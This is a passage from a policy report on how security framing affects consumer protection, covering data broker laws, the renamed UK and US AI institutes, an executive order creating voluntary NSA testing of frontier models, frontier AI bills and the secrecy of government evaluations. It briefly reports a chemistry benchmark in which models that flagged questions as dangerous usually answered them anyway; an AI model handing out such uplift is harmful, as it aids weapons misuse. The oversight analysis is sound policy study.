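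PADFAA gives the FTC a stronger legal position than that. Congress told the agency to treat violations like breaches of its own rules on unfair practices, for which a court can impose penalties, award damages and order public notice. In principle, the people whose records a broker sold to China could receive compensation, but only if the FTC found a violation and brought a case.

### What the FTC and the Justice Department have done

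On February 9, 2026, nearly 20 months after PADFAA took effect, the FTC wrote to 13 data brokers. The FTC (2026) said it had found each company offering "solutions and insights" involving people's status as members of the armed forces. It told the companies to review their practices and warned of penalties. The agency did not name them, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Cautions Data Brokers Against Sharing With China, Russia* (2026).

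Bloomberg Law described the letters as a response to concerns that the brokers had unlawfully given data to foreign adversaries. But the letter itself does not allege a sale to any of the four countries, and it says that receiving it does not imply illegal conduct. A company could comply with PADFAA and still sell the same lists of soldiers to any American customer.

The bulk data rule has less of an enforcement record. The Justice Department's 90-day grace period ended on July 8, 2025, and the last duties, including audits, took effect on October 6, according to the law firm Orrick (2025). By August 2026, no Justice Department case under the rule was public. In May 2026, the department's web page on the program listed the rule, a compliance guide and other background documents, but no cases. The newest item was a September 2025 update to its FAQ.

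Lee Licata, who helped run the program at the Justice Department, wrote in *Closing the Front Door* (2026) that it had "largely remained inert" since the department published its guidance in April 2025. The department has estimated that the program needs about $15 million a year, but the administration requested nothing for it in the 2027 budget. EPIC has also described the program's staff as "gutted". Licata wants Congress to fund the program and write it into law, so he has a reason to stress its weakness. Anderson and colleagues wrote in the same month as Licata that "enforcement is active", but their guide names no Justice Department cases, and their firm advises companies on complying with the rule.

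Enforcement may be under way despite the lack of public cases. A lawyer quoted in *DOJ Poised to Pounce on Data Security Violators* had anecdotal evidence that the Justice Department was already looking for violations. Federal investigators usually work in private, and the rule's penalty process begins with a notice to the company, which can then settle. Cases about complicated commercial deals can take years, and the whole rule had been in force for only ten months by August. The rule may also be deterring sales. Licata reports that companies are spending heavily on mapping their data and checking their suppliers, which suggests they take it seriously.

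Still, a company deciding how much effort to put into compliance can see that nobody has been publicly penalized for a violation. Companies also have no published penalties from which to learn how the department reads the terms that are harder to interpret, such as when a seller "should have known" who was behind a buyer.

California's registry offers a partial check on what brokers are doing. Bloomberg Law's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the state published filings from more than 500 brokers about their business in 2025. EPIC's *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026) counted 33 that said they had sold data to, or shared it with, the governments or companies of China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Seven of them then told EPIC that their filings were wrong. Of the remaining 26,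 three reported collecting precise locations.

None of the filings proves a violation, because they list what a broker collects and what kinds of customer it has, but not which data went to which customer, or how much. A broker that holds location records may have sold a Chinese client only business contacts. The bulk data rule also did not apply for the first three months of 2025, though PADFAA applied all year. EPIC adds that if some brokers wrongly reported such sales, others may have wrongly denied them.

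The filings do give the FTC and the Justice Department a short list of companies to question, and EPIC suggested that the agencies use it. Brokers must register every January and report on the previous year, according to CalPrivacy's *California Data Broker Registry*. The filings due in January 2027 will cover 2026, the first full calendar year in which both measures applied. If the number of brokers reporting such sales barely changes in those filings, that would suggest the threat of penalties has had little effect.

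### What the people in the files get

Both measures protect Americans as a population from a few foreign governments, and protect soldiers and officials most. They do little for people endangered by an American buyer. EPIC gives the example of Epsilon, a large marketing company that the Justice Department charged with knowingly selling data on millions of older Americans, some with dementia, to criminal scammers for a decade. The bulk data rule would not have stopped Epsilon from selling to a scammer in Florida.

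Licata thinks these critics expect the wrong thing of the rule. Privacy laws let each person consent, object or ask for deletion, but an enemy studying military units wants the whole dataset and is little hindered by a few opt-outs. The low take-up of California's deletion system supports Licata. But the argument applies only to privacy laws that depend on individual choice. A flat ban on selling sensitive data, like Maryland's, or an FTC order that makes a broker delete its files, would shrink the dataset without each person having to act.

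If a broker illegally sold someone's records to a Chinese company, that person would probably never find out. The bulk data rule requires companies to report suspected breaches and rejected offers to the Justice Department, but neither the rule nor PADFAA requires them to tell the people affected. Neither measure orders the seller to delete the data, and an American court would have little power to make a buyer in China delete its copy. Civil penalties would go to the government.

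Ordinary fraud law did better for Epsilon's victims. The company agreed in 2021 to pay $150 million, most of it into a fund to compensate them.

Private citizens cannot sue under the bulk data rule, but it may still lead to compensation indirectly. Anderson and colleagues describe several lawsuits that rely on the rule through the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a 1986 law against wiretapping. That law lets a company intercept a message if one party to it has consented, unless the company's purpose was to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The plaintiffs allege that advertising companies intercepted people's web activity and passed it to firms linked to countries of concern. They argue that this broke the bulk data rule, so the interception had an unlawful purpose.

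On June 16, 2026, a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss one of these suits, *Baker v. Index Exchange*. Another, against Google, is now part of a group of cases in California named after the rule. As of August, the suits were at an early stage, and the plaintiffs still had to prove that the data went where they said it did.

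## Which institutions gain the work and which lose it

The regulation of data sales does not support the prediction that consumer agencies lose work once security officials take an interest. The FTC settled with Kochava a year after the Justice Department's rule took effect, and PADFAA gave the agency a second way to pursue data brokers. The consumer bureau did drop its data broker proposal, but it did not cite security officials' involvement as a reason. AI testing offers more direct evidence, because Britain and the United States changed the missions of their existing institutes.

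### Britain's institute drops bias and keeps fraud

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023 to explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. By early 2025 its remit covered crime and security, AI's wider effects on society, the risk of systems becoming autonomous, and how well safety measures worked. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025.

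Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. The institute would concentrate on how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute's other partners included the defense ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

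Kyle kept fraud and child abuse, which harm individuals, so he did not simply replace protecting people with protecting the state. The subjects he kept all involve someone who intends harm, while bias usually does not. For example, an employer can buy a recruitment tool in good faith and still reject qualified applicants because of their race. The British change fits well with Wæver's complaint that thinking in terms of security leads people to look for hostile intent and deal badly with damage nobody intended.

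Kyle told Onwurah that the technology department was handling the dropped subjects elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are safe and reliable enough to adopt. The government opened the Challenge, a small grant competition, in October 2023 with up to £400,000 for teams tackling bias in particular systems. It does not test the newest models for bias. Neither program is about freedom of speech. Kyle's letter did not mention misinformation, the other social harm Sunak had named.

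Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" by the removal of bias. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organization Full Fact worried that the government would leave decisions about training data to the most powerful internet platforms.

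The AI Now Institute, an American research group, had a different objection. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, welcomed signs that the British institute might examine the risks of using AI in defense, but warned that officials acting "under the banner of security" might check these systems superficially and approve them before they were ready. She wanted the evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. On this view, the institute could do too little for security regardless of how it handled bias.

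On the day of the announcement, Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he went further and presented the security priorities as those the staff had "always focussed on". That claim is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description of the institute, but it probably describes fairly where most of the research effort had gone. Kyle also kept one concern from the old safety agenda, that the models themselves could be dangerous without anyone misusing them.

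Under its new name, the institute has also kept studying some questions that would concern a consumer agency. In December 2025 it published survey results in which about a third of British respondents said they had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year.

### The American center gets a new remit and a new master

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST in late 2023 to work on individual rights as well as public safety and national security. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test major new models before and after release. The institute lost its fairness work before it was renamed. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had told outside researchers working with the institute to remove mentions of "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" from their agreed tasks and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

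On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. He justified the change partly by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The new center would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. It would lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and examine foreign AI systems for back doors and covert influence. It would also argue against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American technology.

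Lutnick had therefore given CAISI both a security job and a trade job. This is closer to Abiri's worry about security as a reason for leniency than to Wæver's worry about emergency powers. In September 2025, CAISI released its first prominent work under the new remit, an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The evaluation found them weaker and less secure than American models and measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. An AI safety institute might well have tested DeepSeek too, but it would have had less reason to make the developer's nationality the main point.

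More recent work concentrates on weapons. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions, developed with the center, about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. The government picked chemistry when Scale asked which national security subject to start with, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They typically answered half correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway. Khlaaf's point about independence applies here, since Scale also sells training data to AI companies.

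By then the center had its third name, and FedScoop described it as "recently renamed". On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) used the new initials, CAISSI, in requesting public comments on a draft. ("Uplift" is the help a model gives someone beyond what that person already knows.) The new name fits Trump's executive order that the government call AI "super intelligence". In *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, Dinner (2026) found that NASA was rushing to comply with the order. Unlike the 2025 change, the 2026 one seems to affect only vocabulary, since the center is still working on the same kinds of risk.

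The larger change in 2026 was in who runs the center. In April its new director lost the job within days of getting it, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

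Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings to please AI companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money, which it needs. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's, and it has stopped publishing its model evaluations.

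So far the Commerce Department has lost control of the center mainly to the White House, not to an intelligence agency. But the intelligence agencies have gained influence through a presidential appointment. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead in the technology. He also formed a body called the Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Congress could give the center a firmer legal basis. In June the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

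### Executive Order 14409: who does what, and by when

Trump signed EO 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Most of it is instructions to agencies, nearly all with deadlines.

| Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems | Give priority to defending national security systems against cyberattack | 30 days |
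| Department of War | Do the same for the department's own systems | 30 days |
| Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue directives and guidance to protect civilian federal systems, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools | 30 days |
| Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director | Form a clearinghouse with industry to find, confirm and repair software flaws | 30 days |
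| Office of Management and Budget | Check whether grant programs can fund AI that detects flaws | 30 days |
| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 60 days |
| Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Develop classified benchmarks and design the voluntary testing framework | 60 days |
| Attorney general | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |

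The order doesn't mention the FTC, any other consumer agency, or CAISI. It includes the Commerce Department only through NIST, one of the offices that Treasury, the NSA and CISA must consult. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, compared the signed text with a May draft and found that the draft's consultation process didn't include Commerce.

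The most important power goes to the director of the NSA, who decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in WSGR Data Advisor, stresses that Trump could have given this decision to a civilian regulator or standards body, such as the Commerce Department. The order doesn't define the "advanced cyber capabilities" that make a model covered. The firm expects the definition to come from the classified benchmarking, which would give developers little basis for challenging a decision.

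Testing is voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies, and may work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will receive it early. The government gets access for up to 30 days, ending when the first of those partners, perhaps a bank or a power company, receives the model. The public release may come much later. The May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory license for new models.

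This arrangement overlaps with CAISI's existing agreements, under which Commerce Department staff test new OpenAI and Anthropic models before release for cyberattack skills, among other things. A company taking part in both could give the same unreleased model to two parts of the government for similar tests. Only the NSA's result decides whether the model gets special treatment under the order. The order's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so chemical and biological risks stay with CAISI. Reuters reports that CAISI now has a part in the pre-release testing framework, though the order gave it none.

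In cybersecurity, the NSA joined a civilian tester and took on the most important decision. No consumer agency lost work, since none was testing models for hacking ability.

The order also covers fraud, but only narrowly. It directs the attorney general to use the laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers, or who use AI during a break-in to commit other crimes. A scammer who clones a grandson's voice to persuade a woman to wire her savings doesn't have to break into a computer, so the order gives that case no priority. Protecting her is still mostly the job of the FTC, the police and the states.

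### Consumer agencies take on foreign targets

Some work has moved in the opposite direction, with consumer agencies taking on security cases. To enforce PADFAA, the FTC has to work out who owns or directs a buyer, which is more like a sanctions investigation than a case about a misleading advertisement. The agency has not yet brought a public case, so it is hard to judge how well it does this.

The FTC has also used its older powers against companies linked to China. In September 2025 it accused Apitor, a Chinese maker of toy robots, of letting a company in China collect children's locations through Apitor's app without their parents' consent. The case relied on the federal children's privacy law, which applies equally to American toy makers. The FTC didn't have to show that any Chinese official had seen the data.

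State attorneys general have made the most use of this approach. In June 2024 Arkansas sued the Chinese-founded shopping app Temu under the state's deceptive trade practices law, claiming that the app worked like malware and gave itself access to almost everything on a user's phone. Nebraska brought a similar case a year later. Temu denies the claims. These officials mention the Chinese Communist Party in their press releases, but in court they must prove that a company deceived or harmed consumers.

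A Texas case from December 2025 shows why the legal basis matters. Attorney General Ken Paxton sued five television makers over software that identifies what people watch by capturing images of the screen. Two of them, Hisense and TCL, are Chinese, and Paxton warned that Beijing could demand their data, but he also sued Samsung, LG and Sony over the same practice. A federal security rule about foreign adversaries would have covered the two Chinese companies but would not have protected viewers with Korean or Japanese sets.

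The US Cyber Trust Mark fared less well in security politics. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, approved this voluntary label in March 2024 for internet-connected devices such as baby monitors and home cameras. A manufacturer whose product passed security tests could print a shield logo on the box, and shoppers could scan a code for details. The label was designed to help consumers, but poorly protected devices also worry security agencies because criminals and foreign governments can take them over in large numbers.

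The FCC chose UL Solutions, an American product-testing company, to run the program. In 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the agency began investigating UL's ties to China, where the company has testing laboratories. UL withdrew in December 2025, before any product had carried the label. The FCC did not cancel the program, and in June 2025 Trump had kept a Biden-era plan to require the label on connected consumer devices sold to the government from January 2027. There may have been good reasons to investigate UL, but the program lost its administrator because of the inquiry, and in the meantime shoppers had no label to help them tell a secure camera from an insecure one.

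The label is the clearest case of security concerns getting in the way of consumer protection. But it doesn't fit the theory well, because nobody took the work away from the FCC, which both ran the consumer program and raised the security objection to it.

### Did work on chatbots, fraud and discrimination suffer?

Security work would crowd out consumer work if it took staff, money or political attention that consumer work needed. Work on chatbots and children has, if anything, grown since CAISI changed its remit. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots as companions. California passed a law on companion chatbots a month later. The House agreement of June 2026 on children's internet safety came within weeks of EO 14409.

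In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen asked for binding safety standards for advanced AI (published by ARI, 2026). The groups argued from national security and even the survival of humanity, and listed child chatbot safety among the "other important measures" that deserved attention. This is weak evidence that they now care less about chatbots, because the letter was about frontier models and the groups can campaign for children at other times.

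The record on fraud is mixed. The FTC continued to sue companies that made false claims about AI products, including Air AI in August 2025. But in December 2025 it canceled its own order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, under Trump's AI Action Plan, which had called for a review of past FTC orders that might hold back AI innovation. In Congress, proposals on AI impersonation have not gone far. The NO FAKES Act, which would give people a right over digital copies of their voice and appearance, was among the many bills still pending in August, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Security policy is hard to blame for that, since Congress was already slow on such bills.

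Work on discrimination lost the most. Britain took bias out of its institute's remit, and NIST told its partners to stop working on fairness. In January 2025 the US agency that enforces equal employment law removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. That April, Trump ordered federal agencies to give the lowest priority to cases about "disparate impact", in which a practice harms one group more than others and no proof of intent is required. Most complaints about biased algorithms are of this kind. States have continued some of the work. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

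In Britain, the security frame probably contributed to the loss of work on bias, because Kyle removed bias from the institute's remit in the same announcement that made security its purpose. The American decisions had another origin, since Trump opposes this approach to civil rights law in every field, including those unrelated to AI or security. The consumer bureau's troubles didn't come from the security frame either. In April 2025 the administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the bureau's 1,700 employees, and the courts stopped it for a time. Officials wanted a smaller bureau and did not propose to give its work to a security agency.

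The timing of these American cuts also suggests that security work did not crowd out consumer protection. Most came more than a year before EO 14409, when the security agencies had taken on little new AI work that could compete for money or staff. Consumer protection shrank in several places at once, and political hostility to regulation explains most of the decline better than competition from the security agencies does.

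### Three bills and a new regulator in the Commerce Department

If Congress acts on frontier AI, it may settle who is in charge. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills were in circulation by early December 2026, and all would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The regulator would organize evaluations of advanced models and could block dangerous ones.

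| Bill | Lead sponsors | Stage in early December 2026 | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan (D), with Rep. Jay Obernolte (R) on the July version | In House committees since July, later revised | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Announced December 3 | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

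The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. The July text defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original run and later substantial changes, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it begins training such a model, so its duties could start well before it has a product to sell. The House sent the bill to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. The energy and commerce committee also handles consumer privacy, and the general privacy bill collapsed there in 2024.

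The consumer group Public Knowledge also likes the bill. In an analysis for the group, Nicholas Garcia wrote that "the frontier needs real rules, not voluntary guardrails". Rep. Lori Trahan's office promoted the analysis in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. That was before the stricter bills appeared.

Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest on releases because it amounts to a licensing system, which EO 14409 expressly avoids creating. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presented the bill as oversight of the most dangerous AI development. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect make the administration's current practice official, so they seem to regard the voluntary framework as less voluntary than it looks on paper. The White House is also setting its own requirements. The Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers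 until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

The SAFE AI Act would regulate companies most closely. It would place evaluators inside them, make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its provisions would take 18 months to begin. The sponsors' outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs justified the plan by citing public safety, critical infrastructure and national security together. She said that "no industry gets to police itself", an argument that a consumer advocate could make about cars or medicines.

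These sponsors have therefore used security language without giving the work to the security agencies. They could have done so, as a bill introduced in July by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, shows. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The three main bills also don't follow the pattern of strict rules for foreigners and lenient ones for domestic firms, because most of the companies they would bind are American. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, so state attorneys general would keep their part of the work.

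None of the bills would make the FTC the main regulator of frontier AI. The Commerce Department falls somewhere between the consumer-protection and security frames, since its work ranges from technical standards to export controls, and Lutnick assigned CAISI to defend American companies from foreign rules. A regulator there would also have to avoid what happened to CAISI, where the White House was able to start moving senior staff into its own offices without a vote in Congress.

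## What the public can still see

In June 2026 the White House told the AI testing center, then called CAISI, to stop publishing its reviews of AI models, and it did not need Congress for that either. This fits the prediction that officials publish less once they frame a harm as a security threat. The Justice Department's bulk data rule does not fit the prediction well, because the department wrote the rule in public and changed it after objections.

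### The halt to CAISI's published evaluations

According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put EO 14409 into effect. *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported the instruction on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. The reported reason was a growing fear that the most advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. One of those models was Mythos, which Anthropic had at first given only to selected companies and organizations so that they could look for security flaws. Anthropic released a public version with extra safeguards in the same week as the Journal's story.

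Administration officials were also arguing about who should do the testing. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, while some officials complained that it gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. That rivalry, as well as fear of misuse, may therefore have contributed to the halt. A White House spokeswoman answered the Journal in general terms, calling Trump's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort".

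The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies, so the halt mainly affected people outside the government. It has lasted longer than the reported explanation suggests. The White House finished its testing framework in August, but in November the Associated Press was still reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research.

The security frame alone doesn't easily explain why CAISI stopped publishing. In late 2024, as the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published results from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, including their biological and cyber capabilities. It kept publishing after Lutnick gave it a security remit in June 2025, though its best-known evaluations were of Chinese models. It stopped only when the White House set up a classified program alongside it.

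Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role in testing and asked only that CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible", arguing that American researchers and companies build on open findings. He also cited CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek's models, the latest from May 1, 2026, as useful warnings to American businesses. His office released the letter four days later under a headline about "America's competitive edge". Budd made a security argument for openness, which counts against the view that the security frame always leads to secrecy.

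### What officials keep secret under EO 14409

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy proposal by Mingyan Liu, notes that the order's benchmarks are classified, with no public definition of a "covered frontier model" and no published criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access.

Liu worries most that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake. As Budd reads the order, the director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

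The government has not said who is taking part, either. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies had joined the program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In 2024, by contrast, the AI Safety Institute announced its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Without a list, the public cannot tell whether the voluntary program includes all the leading developers or only the most willing ones.

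Protect Democracy, a nonprofit legal group, requested records about the review policy under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for them. The government responded quickly, releasing a first batch of 132 pages from the White House science office in September 2026, but officials had blacked out nearly everything. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little more from the pages than that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the AI industry.

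The blank pages are weak evidence about the policy. The Act lets agencies withhold internal discussions and confidential business information as well as classified material, so a civilian agency's first batch of records about an unfinished policy might have looked much the same. The White House's failure to publish the finished framework is stronger evidence, because companies are already supposed to be using it. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, called secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse." She expected to agree soon on a schedule for releasing more records.

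Liu proposes a way to check the NSA's work without publishing its tests. The Defense Department would choose federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's national security center or MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the benchmarks. These centers have secure facilities and suitable staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. Liu admits that the extra step would take time and money. The centers would also be less independent of the government than of the developers, because the agencies that run the benchmarking regularly sponsor them.

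### What has come out since June

Officials still publish some information about AI testing. On July 27 NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that it will supply exclusive data for grading how models perform in selected areas. Exclusive data is useful because a model that has seen the test questions during training can score higher than its abilities warrant.

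Scale AI's chemistry questions came out in October, after the halt, and in November NIST asked for public comments on its draft about measuring uplift.

The government still publishes its methods and invites outsiders to criticize them, but it no longer publishes its findings about particular models. Developers usually release their own safety reports, which give some information about each new model. Readers could previously compare a few of those reports with a government evaluation.

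The chemistry results are hard to reconcile with the reasons given for the halt. Scale was able to report how well models answered its chemistry questions, even though that chemistry could be used for harm. This suggests officials do not consider every summary of a dangerous capability too risky to release.

### When secrecy is justified

Officials have two good reasons to withhold some results. A detailed account of what a model can do might help criminals decide which model to use or steal and work out how to get around its safeguards. Companies may also share more if they trust the government to keep it private. This matters a great deal in a voluntary program, because a developer that fears a bad public score can decline to hand over its model. The government would then know less about it than it does now.

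These reasons are much stronger for some kinds of information than for others.

| Information | Reason to keep it secret | How strong the reason is |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers | Developers could train models on them and spoil the test | Strong |
| Ways around a model's safeguards, and software flaws the model has found | Attackers could use them immediately | Strong until someone fixes the problem |
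| Results for an unreleased model | Companies might stop giving the government early access | Strong until release |
| The score that makes a model "covered" | A developer could tune a model to fall just below it | Moderate, since developers also need to know the rule |
| Summary results for a released model | Attackers would learn which model is most useful | Moderate, since they can try the models themselves |
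| Results for a model that anyone can download | The same | Weak, since nobody supplied the model in confidence |
| Names of the companies taking part | Companies may prefer not to say | Weak |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | A list of partners could guide attackers, but criteria would not | Weak |

The June instruction made no such distinctions, as far as anyone has reported. It stopped reports on downloadable Chinese models, for which the case for secrecy is weakest, along with reports on anything more sensitive. Computer security researchers handle a similar problem by telling a software maker about a flaw privately, giving it time to produce a fix, and then publishing. CAISI could similarly release short summaries after a model has gone on sale and its developer has had time to fix any weaknesses.

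A company also has less reason to fix a weakness if it knows the government's finding will stay private. Secrecy therefore harms security in a way the government cannot easily measure, because outsiders who might have found mistakes never see the results.

### The bulk data rule: a public text, private decisions

The Justice Department's bulk data rule is the best evidence against the prediction that treating consumer harms as security threats makes policymaking more secretive. The department took public comments on the rule twice, and the consumer bureau's process for its failed proposal on data brokers was no more open.

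The difference between this rule and the AI testing program probably comes from their legal form. Companies that break the data rule can face fines and their staff can face prison, so the government has to publish exactly what the rule forbids. Testing under EO 14409 is voluntary, so officials could design the framework without seeking public comment or publishing the result. If this explanation is right, voluntary testing, which the AI companies prefer to licensing, also leaves the public with less information. A compulsory system would probably need published standards, even if the NSA ran it.

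Much of what happens after the data rule is written stays private. A general license has to be public because many companies may rely on it. A specific license goes to a single applicant, and the people whose records the deal involves would normally have no way of knowing about it. Companies report suspected breaches and rejected offers only to the Justice Department. The government can also ask judges to consider evidence that the public never sees, as it did in the TikTok case.

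| Stage | Bulk data rule | FTC cases against data brokers |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Public, with two rounds of comments | Congress set a broad standard, which the FTC applies case by case |
| Investigation | Private | Private |
| Accusation | None public by August 2026 | Public complaint describing what the company did |
| Exceptions | General licenses are public, but specific ones go to one applicant | Written into the public order |
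| Result | No published penalties by August 2026 | Public order |

The FTC's complaint against Kochava was public for almost four years before the settlement. Other brokers could read what the agency objected to, reporters could question the company, and people who had visited a clinic could see why the sales might matter to them. When the FTC settles a case itself instead of going to court, it usually gives the public 30 days to comment on the proposed order before making it final. Readers could see that the proposed Gravy Analytics order made an exception for some national security work. The public might never notice if a company got a specific license from the Justice Department for a similar deal.

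The comparison makes the FTC look a little more open than it is, because its record under PADFAA looks more like the Justice Department's. When it warned 13 brokers in February 2026, it published the letter but not their names. The FTC also investigates in private, and most of its cases settle, so the evidence rarely comes out at trial. The Justice Department, for its part, may have published no penalties because it has not yet imposed any. Its openness since the rule took effect will be easier to judge once it finishes a case.

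So far the public has learned more about foreign sales from California's privacy law than from either federal measure. In a passage that EPIC reposted, Licata stressed that the information about the 33 brokers did not come from a sting or a leak.

### What the government buys

The government withholds much more about data that its own agencies buy. Intelligence officials call this data "commercially available information". A panel's report published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, defines the term as information for sale to the general public and treats it as a kind of publicly available information. Purchased data can identify people who attend protests or take part in particular religious activities, according to CBS News. In a coalition letter to Congress in August, EPIC (2026) quoted Michael Morell, a former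 deputy director of the CIA, who has said that intelligence officers who collected the same information by traditional methods would classify it and "keep it in a safe".

Buying the data also lets agencies avoid legal limits on collecting it. Bowman and Dwyer (2026), in slides for California's privacy agency, describe two protections that usually apply. The Fourth Amendment generally requires investigators to get a warrant for sensitive records, such as a phone company's records of where a phone has been. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts what phone and internet companies may hand over without legal process. An agency that buys similar records from a data broker needs neither a warrant nor a court order. Privacy advocates call this the data broker loophole.

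The official definition describes some of these purchases poorly, because the public cannot buy the tools that police use to follow phones, as an article on Lawfare explains. Agencies buy licenses for tracking software, then enter a phone's details or select an area on a map. The companies that make it sell only to law enforcement and often help identify a phone's owner. Two that have sold data to federal agencies, Venntel and Babel Street, go to great lengths to avoid disclosure. The underlying records, however, are often on general sale, as the Datastream file and the Duke purchases showed.

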